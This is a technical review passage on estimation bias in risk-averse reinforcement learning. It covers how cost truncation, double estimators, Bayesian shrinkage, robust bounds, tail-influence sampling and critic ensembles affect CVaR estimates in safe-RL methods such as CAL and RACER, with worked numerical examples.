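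Truncation affects sparse costs differently. Suppose an action has a 1% chance of causing an accident that costs 100, and otherwise costs nothing. Dropping the lowest 20% of the cost distribution removes only zeros, so the mean rises from 1 to 1.25 and the 5% CVaR from 20 to 25. If the data contain no accident, both estimates stay at zero. Repeated truncation can also exaggerate a risk that the critic already represents. In a chain of fixed steps leading to this action, and with enough atoms to represent the accident, each truncation divides the accident's estimated probability by 0.8, so the estimate reaches 1 after 21 steps.

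Li and colleagues turned truncation off in Safe Navigation because its costs and main rewards are sparse, and dropping too many atoms could hinder learning. Without truncation, the cost critics underestimated costs early in training, and the agent exceeded the cost limit. The measured bias later converged to zero, while the comparison methods remained overcautious or unstable. Li and colleagues attribute this to pooling the critics' atoms, and regard the early underestimation, rather than exploration, as the main obstacle in tasks with sparse costs.

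COX-Q used cost truncation only in the Safe Velocity group, where it soon reached test costs near zero along with high returns and kept costs during training mostly below the limit. (The main text gives this limit as 5 per episode and the appendix as 25, but a test cost near zero satisfies either.) Li and colleagues attribute the low test costs partly to truncation. Their ablation can't confirm this, because it compared the full algorithm with a version that had no special exploration and a version with an older exploration rule called ORAC, and all three used the same truncated critics. The ablation does isolate the effect of exploration. Both exploration rules raised costs during training, and the new one kept them within the limit. Testing cost truncation would require running the same algorithm with no cost atoms dropped, which Li and colleagues don't report.

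The driving results also concern exploration, since no version dropped cost atoms. The table compares COX-Q with a version of ORAC that has the same kind of critics. Each test had 2,000 drives.

| Scenario | Method | Test collisions | Test drives that ran out of time | Unsafe events in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | ORAC | 97 | 887 | 3,215 |
| Overtaking | COX-Q | 99 | 0 | 1,665 |
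| Intersection | ORAC | 18 | 12 | 3,589 |
| Intersection | COX-Q | 12 | 0 | 1,123 |
| T-junction | ORAC | 28 | 86 | 3,837 |
| T-junction | COX-Q | 21 | 5 | 1,794 |

COX-Q had far fewer unsafe events in training than ORAC and rarely ran out of time. The differences in collisions are small enough to be due to chance, and each method had only one training run. CAL, which uses deliberately cautious cost estimates, had slightly fewer unsafe events in training than COX-Q in two of the scenarios and about a third fewer at the intersection, but it had more collisions in the tests (186, 23 and 36).

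### Choosing d by task performance

Designers usually choose d by running the agent with different values and keeping the one that earns the most reward, but that value need not give the most accurate critic. The AdaTQC paper applied the same automatic tuning to two other algorithms, and the tuning failed on one task for each, Walker2d and Pixelcopter. On both tasks, it reduced the average bias more than some fixed settings did, yet those fixed settings performed better. A high score can come from better exploration or more stable training, even if the critic's estimates are wrong.

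A small average bias can also hide large errors, because overestimates in some states may cancel underestimates in others. The AdaTQC paper calls this the method's fundamental limitation. It suggests a separate setting for each state, but notes that correcting the bias state by state may be as hard as learning the values.

Rare failures barely affect the score. If one episode in a hundred earns nothing and the rest earn the usual amount, the average return falls by 1%. On Humanoid, the standard deviation between TQC's training runs was 12% of the average return. A designer comparing values of d would be unlikely to notice such a failure, let alone that the critic had underestimated its probability.

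Checking the tail requires counting how often the returns that the agent later receives fall below the 5% quantiles the critics predicted for them. If the quantiles are right, this should happen about 5% of the time. The 200 recent episodes that AdaTQC stores would provide about ten such cases if each episode counted once, from its first state. ACC's 5,000 states and actions come from only about five full-length episodes, and returns from the same episode overlap heavily, so they contain little information about the worst 5%. Neither method makes this check, and a correct count would not be enough to validate the CVaR, which also depends on how far the worst returns fall below the quantile.

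## Separate evaluation, shrinkage and robust bounds

Selection bias arises because the agent evaluates the chosen action on the same data it used to choose it, so the most direct remedy is to evaluate that action on separate data.

### Choosing with one data set and evaluating with another

Van Hasselt's double estimator splits each action's data into two independent halves. The agent chooses the action with the highest estimate on the first half and reports that action's estimate from the second. Sampling error that raised the action's estimate on the first half does not affect the second, so the reported estimate is no more biased than it would be for an action fixed in advance.

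For CVaR, this removes selection bias and leaves threshold bias, which doubles because each half has only half the data. In the example of ten identical actions with 400 trials each, the overestimate falls from 0.20 to about 0.02. (The figures in this section's examples are original calculations unless a source is named.)

Splitting the trials makes the tail estimates noisier. With 400 trials, the worst 5% of each half contains ten observations, compared with 20 for the full sample, so the standard error of the reported CVaR rises from 0.12 to 0.17. The agent also chooses less well, because it ranks the actions on ten tail observations each. In the earlier example of three actions with CVaRs 0.12 apart, it picks the best one 63% of the time instead of 73%, and its average regret rises from 0.04 to 0.06.

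The double estimator can also underestimate the best available value. *Self-correcting Q-Learning* (Zhu and Rigotti, 2021) contrasts this with the ordinary estimator's upward bias. The double estimate is unbiased for the chosen action's value, but that action is sometimes not the best, so the estimate's average cannot exceed the best true value. In the three-action example, ignoring threshold bias, the ordinary estimate is on average 0.03 above the best available CVaR, and the double estimate is on average 0.06 below it.

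Whether this underestimation matters depends on how the estimate is used. An agent that compares the estimate with a safety limit needs the value of the action it will take, and the double estimate gives that value correctly apart from threshold bias. In Q-learning, the target should contain the value of the best next action, so bootstrapping passes the underestimation back to earlier states.

An agent that can collect more data can evaluate its chosen action on new trials instead of splitting the data it has. With ten actions and 400 trials of each, it can choose using all 4,000 trials and then run 400 new trials of the chosen action. This takes 10% more data. The agent chooses as well as before, and the new trials give an estimate with the same standard error of 0.12 and no selection bias.

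Double Q-learning separates choosing actions from evaluating them during learning. It keeps two tables of values and updates one at random after each step. It uses the table being updated to choose the best next action and the other table to evaluate that action. A version for CVaR would rank the next actions by one critic's CVaR and build the target from the other critic's atoms for the top-ranked action. The two critics are never fully independent, because each learns from targets that contain the other's predictions. Double DQN, the version for deep networks, weakens the separation further. It chooses actions with the current network and evaluates them with an older copy of it, so the two networks share many of their errors.

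Self-correcting Q-learning needs no second table. Zhu and Rigotti choose the next action by the score

Qₙ − β(Qₙ − Qₙ₋₁),

where Qₙ is an action's current value and Qₙ₋₁ its previous one, and they use Qₙ of the chosen action in the target. With β = 2, an action whose value has just risen from 5 to 7 scores 3 and loses to one that has stayed at 6. The rule discounts recent jumps because they may be noise.

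In a simplified setting with independent estimates, the bias of this method lies between those of the ordinary and double estimators, and some value of β removes it. That value is unknown in practice. Zhu and Rigotti also acknowledge that successive Q-values are related in a more complicated way than the proof assumes. They recommend setting β between 2 and 4, or higher when rewards are very noisy. They report better results than double Q-learning when rewards have high variance, and a deep version outperformed DQN and Double DQN on several Atari games.

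Applied to CVaR, the rule could select an action because a catastrophe has just lowered its estimate. An action whose estimate dropped from 10 to −1 would score 21 and be selected, so the target would use −1 even if a better action were available. This error is cautious, but it depends on the latest update rather than on the amount of data in the tail.

### Mixing ordinary and double updates

Ordinary Q-learning does better in some problems and double Q-learning in others. *ADDQ* (Döring, Wille and colleagues, 2025) weights the two according to the spread of the learned return distribution.

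They start with a lower bound on overestimation. An agent moves to a state with k actions, whose rewards all have the same normal distribution with standard deviation σ. After an average of N trials per action, and if the agent has explored enough, ordinary Q-learning overestimates the value of moving there by at least

γσ√(log k) / √(π log 2 · N), or about 0.68 γσ√(log k / N).

With ten actions, 400 trials each, σ = 1 and no discounting, the bound is 0.05. This is reasonably close to the actual bias, since the highest of the ten sample means is too high by 0.08 on average. For large samples, the same reasoning applies to CVaR, whose larger standard error raises the bound to 0.13 at α = 0.05. The selection bias is then 0.19.

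The bound grows with σ, which a distributional critic learns but an ordinary critic doesn't. Döring and colleagues prove that when rewards are normally distributed, choosing the action with the highest sample mean doesn't distort that action's sample variance, because the sample mean and sample variance are independent.

ADDQ keeps two distributional critics. For each action, it averages the variances that the two critics predict and divides the result by its average over all actions in that state. The ordinary update gets a weight of 0.75 if this ratio is below 0.75, 0.25 if it is above 1.25, and 0.5 in between. The double update gets the remaining weight. The target mixes the two critics' return distributions in these proportions. Döring and colleagues prove that the values converge to the correct ones in problems with finitely many states and actions, under standard conditions on rewards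 and step sizes.

They tested the method in three settings:

- *A grid world* had a real goal worth 1, a false goal worth 0.65 and a region where each step paid +2 or −2.1 with equal chance. ADDQ's value estimates had much less bias than those of ordinary or double Q-learning. They also had less bias than three methods that use ensembles of value tables.
- *Ten Atari games* had ten training runs each. ADDQ scored higher overall than the ordinary and double versions of two distributional algorithms, and unlike them it never failed completely on a game.
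- *Five MuJoCo tasks* also had ten runs each. ADDQ improved on a single critic and on a plain double critic, but did far worse than the usual method of taking the lower of two critics' predictions. Döring and colleagues expected this result, because overestimation is more severe in these tasks.

All these agents chose actions by their mean return. The rule needs to change for CVaR, because the error of a CVaR estimate depends on the returns below the quantile rather than on the overall variance. A few very high returns can give an action a high variance even when its lower tail is known precisely.

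Choosing by CVaR also tends to make the chosen action's sample variance too low, because it favours samples with little spread. With the ten identical normal actions, the shortfall is only about 6% on average. But in the rare-catastrophe example, the chosen action's sample variance is almost always zero, though its true variance is about 120. ADDQ would then give the ordinary update the most weight for the action that the agent overrates most.

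Mixing two distributions also affects the tail differently from the mean. Suppose one critic predicts a return of 10 with certainty and the other predicts −10 with certainty. An equal mixture has a mean of 0, but its 5% CVaR is −10. For a risk-averse agent, a mixture of critics that disagree is therefore nearly as pessimistic as the lower critic alone.

### Shrinking noisy estimates

Smith and Winkler's own remedy is Bayesian. The agent has only estimates when it decides, so it should infer the likely true values from them.

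Suppose the true CVaRs of the available actions are normally distributed around a mean m with variance τ², and an action's estimate V has a normal error with variance s². The expected true CVaR is then

m + w(V − m), where w = τ²/(τ² + s²).

The formula shrinks each estimate towards m, and the noisiest ones most. If the prior distribution is correct, the revised estimate is right on average, even for the action that the agent picks because of it.

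If s is the same for every action, shrinkage changes the reported values but not their order. With unequal errors, it can change the choice. Suppose m is −20 and τ is 3, and the agent compares two actions:

| | Estimate | s | w | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | −14 | 4 | 0.36 | −17.8 |
| Action B | −16 | 1 | 0.90 | −16.4 |

The plug-in rule takes A and the Bayesian rule takes B. If the two actions have similar tails, A's error is four times as large because A has been tried a sixteenth as often. Shrinkage therefore works against the plug-in rule's tendency to favour rarely tried actions. It doesn't correct the extra threshold bias of those actions, which the agent would have to subtract before shrinking the estimates.

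The prior matters most where there is the least data. If m is wrong by 5 points, the revised estimate for A is wrong by 3.2 points and the one for B by 0.5. If the true m were −10, the correct revised estimates would be −11.4 for A and −15.4 for B, and an agent using −20 would have rejected A, the better option. If the agent set τ too high, at 30, it would barely shrink either estimate, so it would choose A and suffer the curse much as before. Setting τ too low would make it ignore real differences between the options.

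A designer can estimate the prior from the CVaR estimates of all the actions, since their variance across actions is roughly τ² plus the average s². With ten actions, this estimate of the prior is rough. The designer also needs s for each action, and has to estimate it from the same few tail observations as the CVaR.

### Bounds that hold for every option

Distributionally robust optimization doesn't need a prior. It evaluates each option under the worst distribution within a given distance of the empirical distribution, then chooses the option whose worst case is best. If this neighbourhood contains the true distribution with probability 95%, then with at least that probability every option, including the chosen one, is at least as good as its worst-case value. This holds for the mean, the CVaR or any other statistic.

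Bounds that each hold 95% of the time may hold less often for the option the agent chooses. With ten independent options, at least one bound fails about 40% of the time, and the agent may well choose an option whose bound has failed. Liu and colleagues therefore distinguish a pointwise guarantee, which covers any single option fixed in advance, from a uniform one, which covers all options at once.

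How cautious the bounds are depends on how one measures the distance between distributions. The *Wasserstein distance* is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. With more than two uncertain quantities, the radius needed to contain the true distribution shrinks only as N^(−1/d), where N is the number of samples and d is the number of uncertain quantities. For a portfolio of ten assets, halving the radius would take about 1,000 times as much data.

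For a single action's return, the difficulty comes from the small α, not the dimension. The worst distribution within Wasserstein distance η of the empirical one lowers only the worst fraction α of outcomes, by η/α on average. The bound is therefore the plug-in CVaR minus η/α, or minus 20η at α = 0.05. If every action has the same radius η, this penalty is the uniform margin discussed earlier and leaves the ranking of actions unchanged.

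Other methods use a neighbourhood too small to contain the true distribution. For f-divergences, a common family of distances, the worst expected value in a small neighbourhood is approximately the sample average minus a multiple of the standard deviation. This correction shrinks as 1/√N in any dimension, but the guarantee holds only if the set of options has limited complexity.

Liu and colleagues wanted a uniform guarantee without that limit. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, an f-divergence that compares probabilities by the logarithm of their ratio. They prove that, with finitely many possible outcomes, it gives the least cautious bounds of any method that has the same uniform guarantee and responds smoothly enough to the data. The KL divergence can fail when outcomes are continuous, so they combine it with a second distance that lets the observations shift slightly. The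 probability that any option is worse than its bound then falls roughly as e^(−rN), where the designer chooses r. A larger r gives more protection but makes the bounds more pessimistic.

El Karoui, Lim and Vahn (2018), in *Performance-based regularization in mean-CVaR portfolio optimization*, aim for better average results instead of a bound. Their simulated investor has 250 days of normally distributed returns on ten stocks, which leaves 12.5 observations in the worst 5%. The portfolios that the plug-in method chose for a daily return of 0.1% had a true CVaR of loss between 1.3% and 4%.

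Their method still minimizes the estimated CVaR, but it rejects portfolios whose estimated mean or CVaR is too uncertain. It measures the uncertainty of the CVaR estimate with a sample version of the standard error given earlier. El Karoui and colleagues prove that the problem with these limits has the same solution as a convex problem that is easier to compute. In simulations with three models of returns, their portfolios were on average closer than plug-in portfolios to the best possible combinations of risk and return, and they varied less.

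Even with this method, the chosen portfolio's true risk may exceed its estimate. If the limits stay strict enough to exclude the best portfolio, the investor won't find it even with unlimited data. El Karoui and colleagues accept this drawback because investors have limited data.

### A catastrophe absent from the data

An action from the rare-catastrophe example has a 1% chance of returning −100. If 100 trials pass without that return, the action's plug-in 5% CVaR is 10, while its true 5% CVaR is −12. The table shows the estimate for such an action under each correction.

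| Correction | 5% CVaR estimate |
|---|---|
| Choosing on 50 trials and evaluating on the other 50 | 10 |
| Shrinkage, with s estimated from the action's own record | 10 |
| Shrinkage of the catastrophe probability towards 1%, with a prior worth 100 trials | −1 |
| Robust bound that only reweights recorded returns | 10 |
| Robust bound that allows a return of −100, at 95% confidence for one action | −55 |
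| The same bound at 95% confidence for all ten actions | −100 |
| Variance limit | 10 |

Separate evaluation does better than it appears to in the table, because the evaluation half of the chosen action's record may contain a catastrophe. Its estimate is almost unbiased, with an average of −11.6. But in 61% of cases the evaluation half contains no catastrophe, and the estimate is 10, the best possible figure.

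Both methods that estimate their own error from the record fail when the record is clean. The sample variance is then zero, so the shrinkage weight is 1 and the variance limit is always satisfied. An action with one recorded catastrophe has an estimated standard error of 22 points, so a variance limit could reject it and accept the action with the clean record, although their true risks are equal.

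Only methods that use information from outside the record change the estimate. The prior in the third row supplies the size of the catastrophe and its likely frequency, while the robust bounds need only the size. At 95% confidence, they use a catastrophe probability of 2.95%, the highest that would still produce 100 clean trials 5% of the time. To cover all ten actions, the designer can allow each bound a 0.5% chance of failing. This raises the highest probability to 5.2%, so the worst 5% of outcomes are all catastrophes and the bound is −100, the worst possible value.

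None of these corrections makes the agent prefer a safe action that always returns 9. If the designer treats both actions alike, the same prior gives estimates of −2 for the safe action and −1 for the risky one, and the 95% bound for the safe action is slightly below −55. A bound can correctly indicate that both actions might be dangerous, but the records don't justify ranking the safe one higher. The agent needs either more trials or separate knowledge that the safe action cannot cause the catastrophe.

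### Spending evaluation trials on the tail

More trials help most if they go where the tail estimate is uncertain. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, show how to allocate them when an evaluator can start a simulator in any state, take any action and observe the next reward and state. Their method, TIS, estimates the CVaR of a policy fixed in advance:

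1. It samples every state-action pair equally often in a pilot, fits a model to the results and uses the model to estimate the policy's return distribution.
2. For each pilot sample, it calculates how much that outcome would shift the CVaR estimate, adding up the effects at every step where the same pair can occur.
3. The standard deviation of these shifts is the pair's tail influence, σ. The method divides most of the remaining budget in proportion to σ and spreads the rest evenly.
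4. It discards the pilot and computes the CVaR from the new samples alone.

With nᵢ samples of pair i, the mean squared error of the CVaR estimate is approximately the sum of σᵢ²/nᵢ, where σᵢ is the influence of pair i. If two pairs have influences of 3 and 1, splitting N samples equally gives an error of 20/N, while giving three quarters of them to the first pair reduces it to 16/N. The gain is largest when few pairs have any influence. If only one pair in ten does, the ideal allocation has a tenth of the error of equal shares.

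The table gives the mean squared error as a multiple of the error with equal shares, counting the samples used in the pilot. The first two columns of results come from an artificial problem with ten pairs and 400 samples per pair. The last column comes from a seasonal inventory problem.

| Allocation | One pair matters | All matter equally | Inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail influence (TIS) | 0.16 | 4.30 | 0.66 |
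| Influence on the mean | 1.34 | 1.28 | 0.87 |
| Expected number of visits | 1.31 | 1.31 | 0.92 |
| Complete episodes | 1.18 | 0.95 | 2.22 |

In CliffWalking, a standard test in which an agent walks along a cliff edge, TIS had 41% less error than allocation by visits and 76% less than complete episodes with the same resources.

The bad result in the second column occurs because the pilot can miss a pair's rare outcomes, in which case TIS gives that pair too few samples. Bourigault and colleagues therefore also propose an anchored version, which averages the TIS shares with shares based on expected visits. In large samples, the anchored version has at most twice the error of the ideal allocation. In the artificial problem, its error was 0.27 times that of equal shares when one pair mattered and 1.52 times when all pairs did.

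The anchor made a larger difference for language models that answered 50 multiple-choice questions and then reviewed their own answers. With six calls per question, plain TIS did worse than equal shares for two of the six models. For every model, the anchored version's error was between 6% and 9% of the error with equal shares. These tests drew from stored model responses, so they don't measure the cost of live calls.

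A tail-specific allocation has no advantage when every return below the maximum is a rare failure. If such returns have a total probability below α, Bourigault and colleagues show that

CVaR = [mean − (1 − α) × maximum]/α.

The rare-catastrophe example fits this formula: (8.9 − 0.95 × 10)/0.05 = −12. In this regime, the samples that best determine the mean also best determine the CVaR, and a sample's influence on the mean is easier to estimate than its influence on the CVaR. In a test on questions about financial reports, where the median question fell into this regime, an anchored allocation based on the mean beat the tail-based one in 15 of 16 settings.

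If the pilot misses a catastrophe, TIS can detect it only through the samples it spreads evenly or allocates for other reasons. If a pair causes a catastrophe in 1 of every 100 samples on average, a pilot with 50 samples of that pair misses it 61% of the time.

The method also doesn't remove selection bias, because its guarantees apply to one fixed policy. A designer who compares ten policies with TIS and reports the highest estimate still suffers the curse, but less. Selection bias among equally good policies is proportional to the standard error, so 41% less squared error reduces it by about 23%. To remove the rest, the designer would have to run TIS again on the chosen policy with new samples.

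## Pessimism from ensembles of critics

New trials of a dangerous action may cost too much. Many agents instead train several critics on the data they already have, and lower a value estimate, or raise a cost estimate, when the critics disagree. This is *ensemble pessimism*. The critics usually share an architecture and start from different random weights. Training pulls their predictions together for actions that appear in the data. Nothing does this for unfamiliar actions, so the predictions there tend to spread out. (The figures in this section's examples are original calculations unless a source is named.)

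### The minimum and the confidence bound

One rule takes the lowest of the critics' predictions. The other subtracts a multiple of their standard deviation from their average:

pessimistic value = average − β × (standard deviation across critics).

The designer sets β. For costs, the agent takes the highest prediction, or adds the multiple instead of subtracting it. If an agent took the lower of two cost critics' predictions, as SAC does with its reward critics, it would underestimate danger even more.

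With two critics, the minimum equals the confidence bound at β = 1. *On the Theory of Risk-Aware Agents* (Nauman and Cygan, 2023) uses this identity to compare popular algorithms. If the critics predict 4 and 10, the average is 7 and the standard deviation is 3 (dividing by the number of critics), so both rules give 4. The rules differ in larger ensembles because an extra critic can lower the minimum but never raise it. If the critics' errors are independent and normal, the minimum is on average 0.56 standard deviations too low with two critics, 1.16 with five and 1.54 with ten, whereas a bound with a fixed β levels off as critics are added.

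Either rule can apply to a single quantile or to the whole CVaR, and the order of the steps matters. Suppose two critics have 25 atoms each, and the two lowest are −20 and −8 for one critic and −16 and −12 for the other. Their 5% CVaRs are −17.6 and −15.2.

| How the agent combines the critics | 5% CVaR |
|---|---|
| Average the two CVaRs | −16.4 |
| Pool all 50 atoms and compute one CVaR | −16.8 |
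| Take the lower CVaR | −17.6 |
| Take the lower atom at each position, then compute the CVaR | −18.4 |

The last method is more pessimistic than either critic, because it takes the lowest atom from one and the second-lowest from the other. Similarly, the confidence bound subtracts at least as much when it penalizes each atom separately as when it penalizes the CVaR. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also computes a bound for each quantile of cost, but uses the lower bound to encourage exploration.

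Stachowicz and Levine (2024) prove in *RACER* that the pooled CVaR is never above the average of the critics' CVaRs. As with the sample-risk premium, this is because the pooled outcomes must share a single threshold.

### Low CVaR and disagreement

An action's CVaR and the critics' disagreement about it measure different things. If five critics agree that the worst 5% of an action's outcomes average −18, the CVaR is low and the disagreement is zero. Suppose that for a second action each critic predicts a single certain return, and the five predictions are 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18. Each critic's CVaR equals its prediction, so the CVaRs average 10, with a standard deviation of 5.7. More data should bring these predictions together, but it won't raise the −18. The first action's low CVaR reflects *aleatoric uncertainty*, the randomness that remains however much data the agent collects. The disagreement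 about the second reflects *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from limited data or an imperfect model.

CVaR can also measure epistemic uncertainty if the agent averages over possible models instead of possible outcomes. Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a probability distribution over models of the environment, compute the expected return under each model, and average the worst fraction of these expectations. They show that, for a fixed policy and a large sample, this lowers the value by a multiple of its standard error at each step. The multiple plays the role of β in a confidence bound, and is 2.06 when the agent averages over the worst 5% of models. The reduction halves when the data quadruple. As data accumulate, an agent that is cautious only in this way becomes indifferent to a gamble's randomness, because it values each model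 by its mean.

### Maxmin Q-learning

*Maxmin Q-learning* (Lan, Pan and colleagues, 2020) makes the number of critics in the minimum rule an adjustable setting. The agent keeps N estimates of each action's value and picks the action whose lowest estimate is highest. It also uses this highest minimum in the training target. After each step, it updates one randomly chosen estimate on a random batch of past transitions, which keeps the estimates nearly independent.

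They assume that all A actions in the next state are equally good and that every error is independent and uniform between −ε and ε. The average bias of the target is then

γε(1 − 2t), where t is the product of j/(j + 1/N) for j = 1, 2, …, A.

With one critic, this formula reduces to Thrun and Schwartz's. As the number of critics grows, the bias approaches −γε, the largest possible underestimate. The table gives the bias as a multiple of γε.

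| Critics | 2 actions | 10 actions | 100 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| 2 | −0.07 | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| 4 | −0.42 | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| 8 | −0.67 | −0.40 | −0.06 |

Using four critics removes the bias when there are ten actions, but makes the agent far too pessimistic when there are only two. If the number of close choices varies between states, no single number of critics is correct for all of them.

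Lan and colleagues also show that the minimum of the critics' estimates can have lower variance than a single estimate. If the critics divide the data, this requires at least eight of them. With ten actions and the four critics that remove the bias, the variance is 1.28 times that of one critic trained on all the data. They also added noise to the rewards in Mountain Car, a standard test in which a car must climb out of a valley. Maxmin Q-learning remained much more stable than ordinary and double Q-learning as the noise grew.

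In *Regularized Q-learning through Robust Averaging*, Schmitt-Förster and Sutter (2024) object that Maxmin generally needs many critics to remove overestimation. They average the critics and subtract an adjustable margin that shrinks to zero over time. When the agent stores a separate value for every state and action, the margin is the same for every action. It therefore lowers the target without changing which action looks best, and its size doesn't depend on whether the critics disagree.

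### Errors that all the critics share

The Maxmin table assumes the critics' errors are independent, but critics trained on the same records share the errors in those records. A shared error still affects the agent's comparison of actions unless it is the same for every action.

Suppose five critics estimate the CVaR of ten equally good actions. Because the critics use the same record for each action, they share an error with a standard deviation of 1. Each critic also has a separate error with a standard deviation of 0.5. All these errors are normal and independent across actions. Averaging the critics reduces the variance from their separate errors from 0.25 to 0.05 but does not change the shared error. The averaged estimate therefore has an error with a standard deviation of √1.05, or about 1.02. Choosing the action with the best average gives a selection bias of 1.54 × 1.02, or about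 1.58.

The critics' disagreement reflects only their individual errors. If it is 0.5 for every action, offsetting the bias requires β = 1.58/0.5, or about 3.2. Two details raise this figure:

- The standard deviation across five critics, dividing by five, averages only 0.42. This raises the required β to about 3.8.
- An agent that also chooses by the penalized estimate favours actions on which the critics happen to agree, so it pays a smaller penalty than average. The required β is then about 4.4.

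Choosing by the average would need a β of only about 0.8 if the critics had no shared error. Their disagreement looks the same in both cases, so the designer cannot use it to choose β.

Averaging more critics hardly reduces the bias, which would still be 1.54 with infinitely many. Taking the minimum of the five critics leaves a bias of about 1.04, and a minimum over between 500 and 1,000 critics would be needed to remove it.

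Critics that all miss a rare catastrophe are an extreme case of shared error. In the rare-catastrophe example, an action returns −100 in 1% of trials and 10 otherwise, so its true 5% CVaR is −12. In the next table, each of five critics has either learned this distribution correctly or predicts a return of 10 every time.

| Critics that predict the catastrophe | Average CVaR | Confidence bound, β = 1 | Minimum | CVaR of pooled predictions |
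|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| One | 5.6 | −3.2 | −12 | 5.6 |
| Three | −3.2 | −14.0 | −12 | −3.2 |
| All five | −12 | −12 | −12 | −12 |

If at least one critic has learned about the catastrophe, the minimum is exactly right. Pooling is no more cautious than averaging here, because it divides the 1% probability that one critic assigns to the catastrophe by five. But if the records contain no catastrophe, all five critics can fit them perfectly and all estimate 10. No value of β then changes the estimate, because the disagreement is zero.

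Giving each critic a different random sample of the records doesn't solve this. Suppose an action's 100 trials include one catastrophe, and each critic trains on 100 draws from them with replacement. A critic's sample omits the catastrophe 37% of the time, so the critics often disagree about this action. They still agree about a dangerous action whose trials happened to include no catastrophe. The penalty for disagreement therefore falls on the first action, and the agent shifts further towards the second.

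### An upper bound on cost

Many safe-learning agents maximize reward subject to a limit on expected cost. They subtract the estimated excess cost, multiplied by a weight λ, from the reward. During training, λ rises when the estimated cost is above the limit and falls when the estimate is below it. If the limit is 10, the true cost is 11 and the critic estimates 9, λ falls when it should rise, and the agent becomes less careful.

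In *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) measured this problem in SAC-Lag, the version of SAC that uses such a weight. At intervals during training on two tasks, they ran the current policy for 100 episodes, averaged its discounted costs and compared the average with the critic's estimate. SAC-Lag severely underestimated the cost and often exceeded the limit. The paper plots the gap over training but doesn't give its size as a number.

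Wu and colleagues attribute the underestimation to the optimizer's curse and to errors that accumulate through bootstrapping, but the measurement doesn't separate these causes from others. A critic trained on old data may also lag behind a changing policy, and would then misestimate the policy's cost even if the agent never compared actions. The gap is also in the mean cost, so it doesn't directly measure errors in CVaR.

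Conservative Augmented Lagrangian (CAL) counters underestimation by replacing the cost estimate with the average of several cost critics plus a penalty of k times their standard deviation. It uses four critics for robot-running tasks and six for navigation tasks, and k is 0.5 in all but one task, where it is 0.8. In the shared-error example, k = 0.5 would reduce the bias of 1.58 by only about 0.21. CAL uses the penalized estimate to update the policy and λ, but trains each critic on its own target without the penalty. The penalty therefore doesn't accumulate from state to state, though underestimates within each critic still can.

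CAL also makes the weight respond immediately to the estimated cost. In place of λ, the policy update uses

max{0, λ + c × (cost bound − limit)},

where c is a positive constant. With λ = 5, c = 10 and a limit of 20, a cost bound of 20.3 raises the weight to 8 and one of 19.8 lowers it to 3. This steadies the policy near the limit. The agent then collects more data there, the critics come to agree, and the penalty shrinks.

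Wu and colleagues compared CAL with three other methods that reuse old data, running each task six times. CAL learned significantly better from small amounts of data on every task. It also matched the rewards of the best methods that learn only from fresh data, with far fewer samples and violations. One of the three methods, WCSAC, limits the CVaR of cost, which it computes by fitting a normal distribution to the returns. Its poor results don't show that disagreement is a better guide to danger than CVaR, because CAL and WCSAC differ in several other ways.

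The best evidence that the penalty helps is that violations rose significantly when k was set to 0 and the rest of CAL was left unchanged. On two navigation tasks, the agent without the penalty never learned to stay within the limit. Raising k generally lowered costs, but too high a value also reduced the reward. CAL made 20 updates per step on most tasks, more than its competitors. When Wu and colleagues gave the other methods more updates, those methods earned more reward but didn't keep to the limit any better.

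They also tested CAL on an advertising platform with 47,244 advertisers, where the bidding policy could change only once a week. In the fourth week, CAL brought in more than twice the payments of the next-best method. It failed to meet the advertisers' required return on investment in 17.3% of cases, compared with 19.5% for that method.

In a later review of related methods, Li and colleagues credit CAL with strong safety and efficient use of data. But they think the field as a whole still lacks a principled way to explore within a cost limit while learning cautious value estimates.

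### Pooled critics in fast driving

Stachowicz and Levine's RACER trains a robot car to drive fast over rough ground. Each critic in its ensemble predicts a full distribution of returns. The agent pools these distributions and maximizes the CVaR of the worst 10% of outcomes (level 0.9 in the paper's notation). This single risk measure accounts for both the randomness of driving and the disagreement among the critics.

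RACER also begins with a low speed limit, so the car first explores at speeds where a mistake does little damage. It raises the limit only while doing so improves the estimated CVaR, and it trains the critics to give less certain estimates for actions beyond the current limit.

On a real one-tenth-scale car, RACER had two failures during training, neither above 2 metres per second. Ordinary SAC had four, two of them above that speed. RACER's final speed was 3.32 metres per second, compared with 2.92 for SAC. The paper's introduction claims that RACER reduced failures by more than half, but the reported reduction is exactly half, and the counts are too small to rule out chance.

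The simulations provide stronger evidence. For five runs of each method, the table gives the average number of failures over 250,000 training steps, with final speeds in brackets. A failure is a rollover in the first two tasks and a running robot not staying upright in the third.

| Method | Flat ground | Bumpy ground | Running robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 287 (5.87) | 363 (4.23) | 152 (7.67) |
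| RACER | 69 (6.81) | 100 (4.59) | 11 (9.61) |
| RACER without epistemic uncertainty | 122 (6.10) | 165 (4.60) | 23 (9.49) |
| RACER without adaptive limits | 108 (6.92) | 152 (4.67) | 26 (9.35) |

Removing RACER's treatment of epistemic uncertainty raised failures by 77% on flat ground and 65% on bumpy ground. The version without it still achieved about three quarters of the full method's reduction in failures relative to SAC. For the running robot, failure counts varied too much between runs to support a firm conclusion. The experiment also doesn't isolate the ensemble's effect, because RACER creates epistemic uncertainty both by using several critics and by training them to be uncertain about actions outside the limits.

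Stachowicz and Levine also examined the critics just before a simulated rollover. Only one of them predicted the failure. The ensemble helped here because that critic's prediction sharply lowered the CVaR of the pooled distribution, even though the mean stayed high. The failure counts show that the agent became safer, but they do not measure how much it still underestimated the tail risk of the actions it chose.

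### Bounding cost without new data

An offline agent can't test whether its critics have underestimated a cost. *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of bound as CAL for this setting. Its method, DRCORL, compares the average cost plus k standard deviations with the cost limit. It changes the policy to improve the reward when this bound is well below the limit, and to reduce the cost when the bound is well above it. In between, it combines the two changes and removes the parts that conflict.

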